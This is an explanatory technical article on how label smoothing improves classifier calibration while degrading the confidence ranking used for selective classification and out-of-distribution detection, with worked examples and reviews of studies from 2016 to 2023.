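# Why label smoothing degrades selective classification and out-of-distribution detection

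## Label smoothing, calibration and the ranking of confidence

Label smoothing is a technique for training neural network classifiers. An ordinary training label gives a photograph of a beagle probability 1 of being a beagle and 0 of being anything else. Label smoothing takes a small part of that probability, often a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke et al., 2015) introduced it for image recognition and reported that it cut the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by about 0.2 percentage points. Developers have since used it to train image classifiers, speech recognisers and translation systems.

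A classifier outputs a predicted class and a number that can serve as its confidence. People can read this number as a probability, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. They can also use it to rank predictions, so that the system answers when confidence is high and passes the remaining cases to a doctor, a driver or some slower process. Label smoothing often makes the number more accurate as a probability, but experiments from 2022 onwards found that it tends to make the ranking worse.

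### The smoothed loss and its finite gap

A classifier with K classes computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, called the max logit. Its probability, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual confidence score. Only differences between logits affect the softmax. Adding 5 to every logit does not change the probabilities, and the ratio of two probabilities p_j / p_k is exp(z_j − z_k).

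Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, and for classification the standard loss is cross-entropy, −Σ q_k log p_k, where q is the label written as a distribution over classes. With a one-hot label (1 for the labelled class y, 0 elsewhere) the sum shrinks to −log p_y. Label smoothing keeps this formula and replaces the label by a mixture:

q′_k = (1 − α) q_k + α/K

Here α is the strength of the smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and each other class a target of 0.01. With 1,000 classes the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Since cross-entropy is linear in the label, the smoothed loss splits into two parts, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out:

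smoothed loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy against the one-hot label + α × cross-entropy against the uniform distribution

The second part grows as the predicted probabilities move away from uniform, so it acts as a penalty on confidence.

How confident does the smoothed loss want the network to be on a training example? Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution equals the target distribution, so the best p_y is 1 − α + α/K and the best p_j for every other class is α/K. Dividing one by the other gives 1 + K(1 − α)/α. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so taking the logarithm gives the gap at which the loss bottoms out:

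z_y − z_j = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α), for every class j other than y

For α = 0.1, this gap is log 9001, about 9.1, when K = 1000, and log 91, about 4.5, when K = 10. The gap is the same for every wrong class, so the smoothed loss on a beagle photograph is lowest when the logits for "basset hound" and "teapot" are equally far below the logit for "beagle".

With one-hot labels, by contrast, the loss reaches its minimum only at p_y = 1, which no finite logits can produce, so widening the gap between the labelled logit and the others always lowers the loss. Suppose there are ten classes and the labelled logit exceeds each of the other nine by g. The one-hot loss is then log(1 + 9e^(−g)), which is about 0.1 at g = 4.5 and 0.0004 at g = 10, and keeps falling as g grows. Smoothing with α = 0.1 adds 0.09g, which makes the loss 0.98 at g = 2, 0.50 at g = 4.5 and 0.90 at g = 10. The smoothed loss is lowest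 near g = 4.5 and rises as the gap widens further.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, describe the same contrast in trained networks. Hard labels typically make the correct logit much larger than the others, while the incorrect logits can differ widely from one another. Smoothing pushes the gap between the correct logit and each incorrect one towards a constant that depends on α. Because all examples share one set of weights, the network may not reach this target on every training example, and on a new input the gap can take any value.

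### Calibration

The first use of confidence, as a probability, requires calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

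The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin m one takes the average confidence conf(m) and the share of correct predictions acc(m), and then averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions n_m that it holds out of n in total:

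expected calibration error = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are poorly calibrated, nearly always because they are too confident. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had an average confidence substantially above its accuracy. Their explanation follows from the fact that one-hot cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits. Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising confidence, so confidence rises without a matching gain in accuracy on new images.

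A loss that stops favouring larger logit gaps at 4.5 or 9.1 should reduce overconfidence, and label smoothing does improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.150 for a network trained on hard labels and 0.024 for the same architecture trained with α = 0.05. They also reduced the hard-label network's error to 0.021 without retraining by using temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, here 1.9, before the softmax.

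Calibration error is hard to estimate because it depends on the accuracy at each exact confidence value, and a finite test set has few predictions at any one value. People therefore group predictions into bins, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) notes that the binned versions are approximations, and that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without assumptions about the data. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) criticizes calibration error for counting a gap of 0.05 the same wherever it occurs. If a model overstates its confidence by 0.05, the error rate is 50% instead of the expected 45% at a stated confidence of 0.55, but 10% instead of 5%, twice what the user expected, at 0.95. More important here, calibration error is an average over groups of predictions, so it may not identify which prediction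 in a group is wrong.

### Selective classification and out-of-distribution detection

The second use of confidence is selective classification, in which a system abstains when its confidence is too low. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) describe this with a function h that predicts a class for the input x and a function g that assigns a confidence score. The system outputs h(x) if g(x) is at least a threshold t, and otherwise rejects the input. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk, or selective risk, is the error rate among those answers. At 100% coverage, the risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Raising t lowers the coverage and is meant to lower the risk too.

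Sweeping the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, where lower is better. AURC can mislead when two models' curves cross, because one model may have lower risk at 50% coverage and the other at 95%. Comparing the areas then doesn't show which model is better at the coverage a user needs.

AURC also reflects both how often the classifier is right and how well its confidence picks out the errors. To isolate the second, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction in which the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Uninformative confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with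 98% accuracy and random confidence has an AUROC of only 0.5, but its AURC of 0.02 can be lower, and so better, than that of an 80% accurate classifier whose confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. This matters for label smoothing because a technique that raises accuracy can lower the AURC even as the ranking gets worse.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the related task of distinguishing inputs of the kinds seen in training from other inputs. A network trained on bird species will assign some species to a photograph of a truck, since it has no output for "none of these". Detectors again threshold a score, which may be the maximum softmax probability, the max logit or something more elaborate. AUROC applies here too, with each pair made up of one in-distribution and one OOD input instead of one correct and one incorrect prediction. Calibration is of little use here, because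 any species assigned to the truck is wrong. The confidence should therefore be zero, but a softmax over K classes cannot put the top probability below 1/K.

### Chow's rule

The optimal rule for selective classification is to accept an input when the true probability that its predicted class is correct exceeds a threshold. This is known as Chow's rule, after work C. K. Chow published in 1970. Accepting an input carries an expected error of 1 minus that probability, so accepting the inputs with the highest probabilities gives the fewest expected errors for a fixed share of inputs answered. According to Cattelan and Silva, the rule applies to a neural network if its softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, in which case the maximum softmax probability is the best possible confidence score for reducing errors.

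Chow's rule can also be stated with a loss for abstaining. Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative, and a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, with c below one half. The best policy is to answer "positive" when the probability of the positive class exceeds 1 − c, answer "negative" when it falls below c, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this policy requires only knowing which of these three ranges the probability falls in. With c = 0.2, for example, the answer is "positive" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that when users limit the risk or require a minimum coverage instead of setting c, an optimal solution still combines the best classifier with a threshold rule of this kind, with some randomisation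 for inputs exactly on the threshold.

The rule depends only on the order of the true probabilities, so any score that puts inputs in the same order selects the same inputs at every coverage level. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the true probability is raised to the power 1,000. A prediction that is right 99% of the time then has a score of about 0.00004, which is far too low as a probability but still optimal for deciding when to abstain.

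### Ten predictions

A model can be well calibrated without ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. For example, suppose two models each make ten predictions on the same inputs, and each gets eight right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.8 to all ten. Model B assigns 0.99 to the eight correct ones and 0.95 to the two wrong ones.

Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its calibration error is 0. But its confidence does not distinguish the two wrong predictions from the eight correct ones. All 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect prediction are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold on this score accepts either every input or none. Any coverage in between would require picking inputs at random, which would leave the expected risk at 20%.

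Model B is badly calibrated. All ten of its predictions fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where the average confidence is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.982 and the accuracy is 0.8, so the calibration error is 0.182. But every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Any threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 gives 80% coverage with no errors, which is the best a model with 80% accuracy can do. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the best possible ordering as one that makes no errors until coverage exceeds accuracy.

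| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (one bin, 0.9 to 1.0, for B) | 0 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 20% expected | 0% |
| AURC (mean risk over coverages 10%, 20%, …, 100%) | 0.20 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared error of confidence (Brier score) | 0.160 | 0.181 |

The last row shows how a single-number summary can mislead. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), depends on both calibration and ranking, and here it is slightly better for the model whose confidence does not separate its errors from its correct predictions. Model B's calibration error also depends on the bins, and would be 0.198 with bins narrow enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99.

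So neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other. Martin-Maroto and colleagues point out that giving every prediction a confidence equal to the model's accuracy always yields zero calibration error, with any number of bins, but is completely uninformative. Real systems are less extreme than Models A and B, but their calibration and ranking quality can still differ. Among language models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between calibration error and AUROC was generally low and sometimes close to zero.

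The example also roughly illustrates the worry about label smoothing. Replacing Model B with Model A would lower the average confidence from 0.982 to 0.8 and the calibration error to zero. This would look like an improvement by the usual metrics, accuracy and calibration, even though the ability to catch errors would be lost.

### Why lower confidence cannot be the whole explanation

Lowering confidence does not in itself damage the ranking. If a confidence score is passed through a strictly increasing function, one that always turns a higher input into a higher output, every comparison between two predictions stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The risk-coverage curve doesn't change either, since for each old threshold there is a new one that accepts exactly the same inputs. For Model B, a strictly increasing function that maps 0.95 to 0.05 and leaves 0.99 unchanged cuts the calibration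 error from 0.182 to 0.018 (with bins of width 0.1) and keeps the AUROC at 1. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that recalibrating a score in an order-preserving way leaves selective performance unchanged.

Temperature scaling raises each softmax probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature increases the uncertainty of the output for each input and never changes the predicted class. However, it can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability.

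In a problem with 31 classes, one input might have a top probability of 0.70, with 0.01 on each of the other thirty classes, while a second has a top probability of 0.60, with practically all the rest on one other class. At a temperature of 2, the first top probability falls to about 0.22 and the second only to about 0.55, so the order flips. This cannot happen with two classes, because the confidence then depends on a single logit gap and the temperature shrinks all gaps by the same factor.

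In practice the reordering seems to be minor. Rabanser and Papernot tested three architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap from the ideal ordering largely unchanged. A general softening of the outputs therefore probably does not explain a large loss of ranking quality.

The harm is also puzzling because a network that fit its smoothed targets perfectly on every input would keep the ranking of confidence intact and have worse calibration, which is close to the reverse of what experimenters have seen. Where the true probability of the predicted class is π, this network's confidence would be (1 − α)π + α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.46. The formula is strictly increasing in π, so, as Xia and colleagues observe, smoothing the true probabilities preserves their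 ranking, and by Chow's rule the network would abstain optimally. Its calibration would be slightly off, however, because its confidence would be too low on nearly every input it classifies correctly.

Label smoothing improves calibration because cross-entropy models are overconfident on new data, and smoothing offsets this by lowering their confidence. Its effect on ranking is harder to explain. A network trained with smoothing has different weights from one trained without it and makes partly different mistakes, so its confidence need not rank predictions in the same order. Smoothing harms the ranking only if it lowers confidence unevenly, so that some correct predictions fall below wrong ones that they would otherwise have outranked.

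## From calibration aid to first warnings on out-of-distribution detection, 2016 to 2021

Szegedy and colleagues presented label smoothing at a computer vision conference in 2016 as a way to make an image classifier less confident. They described it as the average effect of replacing the correct label, with probability α, with one drawn at random from all the classes. They gave two reasons for reducing confidence. A network that learns to assign full probability to every training label may be overfitting, and so may do worse on new images. Large gaps between the top logit and the others may also make the network slow to adapt, because the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is at most 1 in size. Neither reason concerns ranking predictions, and they reported only classification error for smoothing.

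### Tighter clusters and better calibration

Three years later, Müller and colleagues looked at what smoothing does inside the network. The last layer of a classifier computes the logit for class k by multiplying the activations x of the layer before it by a vector of weights w_k. They treated this vector as a template for the class, since

‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2 x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually roughly constant, so a larger logit means the activations are closer to the template. The smoothed loss pulls each training image's activations towards the template of its own class and holds them equally far from all the other templates.

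To see this in trained networks, they picked three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through the three templates. For airplanes, automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network trained without smoothing produced broad clusters. The network trained with α = 0.1 produced much tighter clusters, arranged in a regular triangle, at almost the same accuracy (86.7% against 86.8%). On ImageNet, they compared two breeds of poodle with the tench, a fish. Without smoothing, the images varied continuously between the tench cluster and the poodles. Smoothing almost eliminated this variation.

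Smoothing also reduced calibration error beyond CIFAR-100, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet and from 0.056 to 0.019 for a network translating English into German. Smoothed networks could still produce a useful range of confidences because the clusters were tight only for training images. Validation images spread out from them towards the centre of the triangle.

Label smoothing does not always improve calibration. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found that smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the calibration error of 18-layer networks from 0.023 to 0.089 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.049 to 0.066 on CIFAR-100. Their cross-entropy models had little overconfidence, so smoothing probably led to underconfidence.

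Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher" network. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained on hard labels had an error rate of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing did better, at 0.59%, but its student did worse, at 0.91%. They attributed the student's higher error rate to lost information. An ordinary teacher's outputs show how much each image resembles the wrong classes, but smoothing trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike. They did not test whether the lost information also matters for detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs.

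### The first tests of out-of-distribution detection

An early comparison seemed to favour smoothing. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-100 with eight recipes, each with and without smoothing. They detected OOD inputs by putting a threshold on the softmax confidence, and averaged the detection error over seven OOD datasets, two of which were pure noise. Smoothing lowered the error in six of the eight recipes. The reduction was small for the plain recipe, from 18.05% to 17.59%, and large when they blanked out part of each training image, from 28.73% to 17.92%. The error rose in the other two recipes. It went from 19.76% to 25.59% with ShakeDrop, a method that perturbs the network's intermediate features, and from 10.95% to 13.56% for the recipe that had the lowest error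 without smoothing.

Chun and colleagues concluded that smoothing improves OOD detection, and suggested that it does so by making predictions less confident in general, but a general reduction in confidence need not change how inputs rank. The results also vary widely between recipes, and the table gives only one figure for each, with no measure of variation across repeated training runs. The table is therefore weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

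In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained WRN-40-2, a 40-layer network with about 2.2 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. For OOD inputs they used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), scenes (LSUN) and a reduced version of ImageNet (Tiny ImageNet). They also used SVHN as OOD data for the CIFAR networks, and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN network. They varied α and measured accuracy, calibration error and the AUROC for OOD detection.

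Every value of α tested lowered the AUROC, and larger values lowered it more. Calibration error, by contrast, first fell to a minimum as α rose from zero, then began to rise. At that minimum, accuracy was better than without smoothing on all three datasets, but OOD detection was already worse. A developer who chose α for accuracy and calibration would therefore have missed the damage. Beyond the minimum, the AUROC dropped sharply for the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

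The CIFAR-100 network showed no comparable drop, and Lee and Cheon do not explain why. The number of classes may be part of the reason. At α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a logit gap of about 6.8 with 100 classes and 4.5 with ten, so the same α restricts the ten-class networks more.

This is better evidence than the earlier comparison, because the decline appeared on three training sets and grew with α. But Lee and Cheon tested only one architecture and presented the AUROC values for the sweep only as curves. Their pairing of SVHN with MNIST is also a questionable test of unfamiliar inputs, since both datasets contain the same ten digits in different styles.

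### Smoothing as outlier exposure in reverse

Lee and Cheon explain the decline by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method for improving OOD detection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced it as a way to teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. They took a trained classifier and continued training it on two kinds of images at once. Images from the original dataset kept their one-hot labels, while images from a large collection of outliers had the uniform distribution as their target. Writing H(a, b) for the cross-entropy of a prediction b against a target a, the loss is

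outlier exposure: H(one-hot label, p_familiar) + λ H(uniform, p_outlier)

Here λ sets the weight of the outliers and was 0.5 in the image experiments. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on other kinds of unfamiliar images, with the maximum softmax probability as the score. Averaged over these test sets, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

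In the same notation, the two-part loss for label smoothing becomes

label smoothing: (1 − α) H(one-hot label, p_familiar) + α H(uniform, p_familiar)

Outlier exposure applies the uniform term to outliers, while label smoothing applies it to in-distribution images. Lee and Cheon therefore describe smoothing as outlier exposure on in-distribution inputs. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on outliers, which widens the confidence gap between them and in-distribution inputs, so lowering confidence on in-distribution inputs should narrow the gap. A larger α gives the uniform term more weight, which fits the steady decline Lee and Cheon observed.

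The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't show why confidence falls less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose a ten-class cross-entropy model has a confidence of 0.99 on a familiar image and 0.95 on an unfamiliar one. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers confidence on the familiar image to about 0.91. Detection gets worse if the unfamiliar image stays at 0.95, because it now ranks above the familiar one, but not if it falls to 0.87, which leaves the order unchanged.

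The smoothed loss contains no unfamiliar images, but training that lowers confidence on familiar images can also lower it on unfamiliar ones, because the same weights process both. Outlier exposure depends on a similar effect, in which training on one kind of outlier helps the model detect others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers could also detect emojis. Label smoothing's push towards uniform outputs might likewise spread from familiar images to unfamiliar ones. Lee and Cheon report only the AUROC, not how far confidence fell in each group.

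Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested temperature scaling on a network trained on STL-10, a ten-class image dataset, using images from ImageNet classes it had not seen. Temperature scaling cut the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.562. They explained that it had reduced confidence on both kinds of input and so made them harder to tell apart. But a narrower gap in confidence lowers the AUROC only if the order of the scores changes. A fall almost to chance would take a great deal of reordering, and they do not show what caused it, so the experiment supports their account less than it first appears to.

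The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that soft labels are always harmful. Mixup is a training method that blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so it also trains the network on softened labels. It raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.833 on the unseen ImageNet classes and from 0.733 to 0.959 on random noise. Mixup gives the softest labels to images that lie between classes, while label smoothing softens every label equally, however clear the image is. This difference might matter for detection, although the result comes from one architecture and two kinds of unfamiliar input.

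Lee and Cheon also tested their idea through distillation, since smoothing is equivalent to learning from a teacher that predicts the uniform distribution for every image. If such a teacher damages OOD detection, a teacher that is good at detection should pass that ability on. They improved a teacher's detection through outlier exposure with Tiny ImageNet, then trained students on its outputs for familiar images only. The students detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the teacher or better. Their AUROC was 0.910 on MNIST, against the teacher's 0.843, and 0.998 on Tiny ImageNet, which they had never seen, against the teacher's 0.9999. Students with a different architecture did about equally well. Outlier exposure had reduced the teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.63% to 75.58%, but the student reached 76.80%. The experiment shows that the probabilities assigned to wrong classes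 on familiar images can affect how a network responds to unfamiliar ones, though it does not show how uniform probabilities cause harm.

### Detection by distance to the training data

A year later, *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a study from Google Research, found that smoothing could help OOD detection. Its detector measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data, instead of using softmax probabilities. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so a low top probability can mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that it is familiar but ambiguous.

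Their method first runs all the training images through the network and stores the activations at several layers. For a new input x, it finds the distance r_i(x) at layer i from the activations of x to the k-th nearest stored activations. In their main experiments k was 1, so this was the distance to the single nearest training image. Layers differ in scale, so the method divides each distance by Q_i, the average distance for familiar inputs at that layer, which it estimates by leaving out one training image at a time. The final score is the average over the M layers:

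T(x) = (1/M) × Σ_i r_i(x) / Q_i

An input counts as out-of-distribution if T(x) exceeds a threshold. The class labels of the neighbours play no part.

The argument for adding label smoothing starts from the tight clusters that Müller and colleagues observed. Bahri and colleagues suppose that smoothing moves all inputs closer to the training data, but moves familiar ones proportionally more. For example, the distance to the nearest training image might shrink from 1 to 0.25 for a familiar input and from 3 to 1.5 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input would then be six times as far away as the familiar one, up from three times.

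They prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. The familiar data fill a convex region, and smoothing shrinks that region towards a point inside it. Unfamiliar points move towards the region's boundary, but more slowly. With enough training data, there is a high probability that the ratio of the unfamiliar distance to the familiar one increases for every such pair, provided that the unfamiliar point lies some minimum distance outside the region. This can only help the ranking, because pairs in the right order already have a ratio above 1 and keep it, while some in the wrong order may rise above 1.

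However, the proof assumes the unequal contraction and does not derive it from the smoothed loss. Müller and colleagues had observed tight clusters among training images, but this does not directly show where unfamiliar inputs go. The support for the assumption is empirical. Bahri and colleagues plotted the distances for two pairs of datasets and found that smoothing shrank them for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but more for the familiar ones.

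They then tested the detector on networks trained on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of photographs of faces that the network sorted into smiling and not smiling. The first two used a small network with three fully connected layers and the others used LeNet5, a small convolutional network. They ran each test five times. Some of the AUROC values were:

| Training set | OOD set | Maximum softmax probability | Distance, no smoothing | Distance, α = 0.1 |
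|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.697 | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.906 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.821 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.633 | 0.573 | 0.598 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.725 | 0.384 | 0.381 |

Smoothing improved the distance score in most pairings, and for SVHN against CIFAR-10 it raised its performance from well below the softmax baseline to above it. Performance generally rose with α and then declined past a value that depended on the datasets, whereas Lee and Cheon had found that smoothing was harmful at every α.

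The results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. Smoothing helped on four of seven OOD sets, and the distance score often did worse than the softmax baseline, with or without smoothing. On SVHN, the distance score was worse than chance, which means that house numbers tended to lie closer to the CIFAR-10 training images than new CIFAR-10 images did, and tighter clusters don't help if unfamiliar inputs fall inside them.

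Together with Lee and Cheon's results, this suggests that the harm may depend on whether a detector uses the network's outputs or its internal features. Smoothing might make the top probability less informative while making distances between features more informative.

In an additional test that complicates this division, Bahri and colleagues measured distances between logits alone, without the earlier layers, and smoothing still helped. The AUROC rose from 0.927 to 0.973 for Fashion-MNIST against a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and from 0.474 to 0.566 for CelebA against CIFAR-10. So how a detector uses a layer's outputs may matter as much as which layer it uses.

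An example with three classes and α = 0.1 shows how this is possible. The smoothed loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the other two by about 3.3, so the training images of the first class might cluster around the logits (3.3, 0, 0). A new image of that class with logits (3.0, 0.1, −0.1) has a top probability of 0.91, while an unfamiliar image with logits (4, −2, 1) has a top probability of 0.95. The softmax score therefore wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more likely to be in-distribution. A distance score ranks them correctly, because the unfamiliar image lies 2.3 from the centre of the cluster and the familiar image only 0.3.

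The two studies used different networks and datasets, so they are not a controlled comparison. Bahri and colleagues give only one set of results for the softmax score, so their tests do not show smoothing harming one score and helping the other in the same network. Their networks were also small and trained for at most 20 passes through the data, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to the large pretrained models that researchers tested from 2023 onwards.

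## Evidence from misclassification detection and large model benchmarks, 2022 to 2023

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether label smoothing makes it harder to catch a network's mistakes on familiar inputs, which the studies of OOD detection did not test. This was part of a broader comparison, first presented in 2022, of whether methods that improve calibration also improve failure prediction. Failure prediction, also called misclassification detection, is the ranking part of selective classification. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the methods make this ranking worse or leave it unchanged.

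### Calibration methods and the detection of errors

The experiments used four main networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a 110-layer ResNet, a WideResNet, a DenseNet and the newer ConvMixer. They also included two smaller networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet, and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The main CIFAR networks trained for 200 passes through the data, and the results are averages over three runs.

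For each network, they compared plain cross-entropy with five training methods that other researchers had shown to improve calibration. These were label smoothing; mixup; focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently; a method that pushes the network towards similar outputs for images of the same class; and a penalty on the size of the logits.

The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.030 for the ResNet and from 0.030 to 0.014 for the DenseNet, and focal loss cut it to 0.016 and 0.014. For label smoothing they show the improvement as a curve for the ResNet. The ranking of predictions on CIFAR-10 got worse:

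| Network | AUROC: cross-entropy | AUROC: mixup | AUROC: smoothing | AURC × 1,000: cross-entropy | AURC × 1,000: mixup | AURC × 1,000: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 16.7 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 19.4 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 18.5 |
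| MobileNetV2 | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.889 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| EfficientNet | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 24.6 |

Label smoothing lowered the AUROC of all six networks by between 2.5 and 8.9 percentage points, well outside the variation between runs. Mixup lowered it less, and hardly at all for the EfficientNet.

A change in accuracy cannot explain the higher AURC. For a classifier with error rate r and a perfect ranking, the AURC is

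best possible AURC = r + (1 − r) log(1 − r)

Zhu and colleagues also report the excess over the best possible AURC. For the ResNet, the best possible value was 0.0020 without smoothing and 0.0019 with it, which corresponds to an error rate of about 6% in both cases. The excess rose from 0.0079 to 0.0226, so the increase in AURC came entirely from how the model ranked its predictions by confidence.

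The damage was also concentrated at strict thresholds. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ResNet's correct predictions also accepts about 45% of its errors, with or without smoothing. Coverage is then about 92% and risk about 3%, so a developer who checked only this threshold would see no harm. Most of the fall in AUROC must come from the accepted errors, because the rejected ones rank below at least 95% of the correct predictions in both networks. The AUROC implies that an accepted error ranks, on average, below roughly 83% of the correct predictions in the cross-entropy model but below only about 63% in the smoothed one.

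Smoothing did less harm on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829 for the ResNet, from 0.878 to 0.868 for the WideResNet and from 0.865 to 0.853 for the DenseNet. Lee and Cheon had similarly found that smoothing harmed OOD detection more in ten-class networks than in a 100-class one. Mixup improved the WideResNet's AURC from 0.0520 to 0.0505, but only because the error rate fell from about 20% to 19%, as the AUROC also fell, from 0.878 to 0.875.

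The ImageNet network, which classified 70.2% of images correctly, showed similar negative effects. These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of models from different developers, because each network's architecture and data stayed the same while the training method changed. However, they tested only one smoothing strength, and most used small images.

### Why calibration and ranking diverge

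Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between calibration and ranking. Calibration is best when the share of correct predictions at each confidence level matches that confidence, while ranking is best when every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. They argue that methods such as label smoothing improve calibration by lowering confidence on all images, and that this erases information about how hard each image is.

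They support this with two observations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Smoothing made the confidence of correct predictions overlap more with that of wrong ones, and it raised the calibration error among correct predictions while lowering it overall. The second observation is weaker evidence. Accuracy among correct predictions is 100%, so their calibration error is 1 minus their average confidence. Any method that lowers this confidence will raise the error, even if it doesn't change how predictions are ranked. The greater overlap is direct evidence of worse ranking, but it doesn't explain why smoothing doesn't lower the confidence of wrong predictions enough to keep them ranked below correct ones.

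Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that calibration can improve without making ranking worse. They improved both by looking for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They reasoned that a correct prediction with a wide margin over the other classes should survive such changes. They combined two existing techniques. One averages the weights from several points in training, and the other, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), trains the network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.005. It lowered confidence on the errors while leaving it high on correct predictions.

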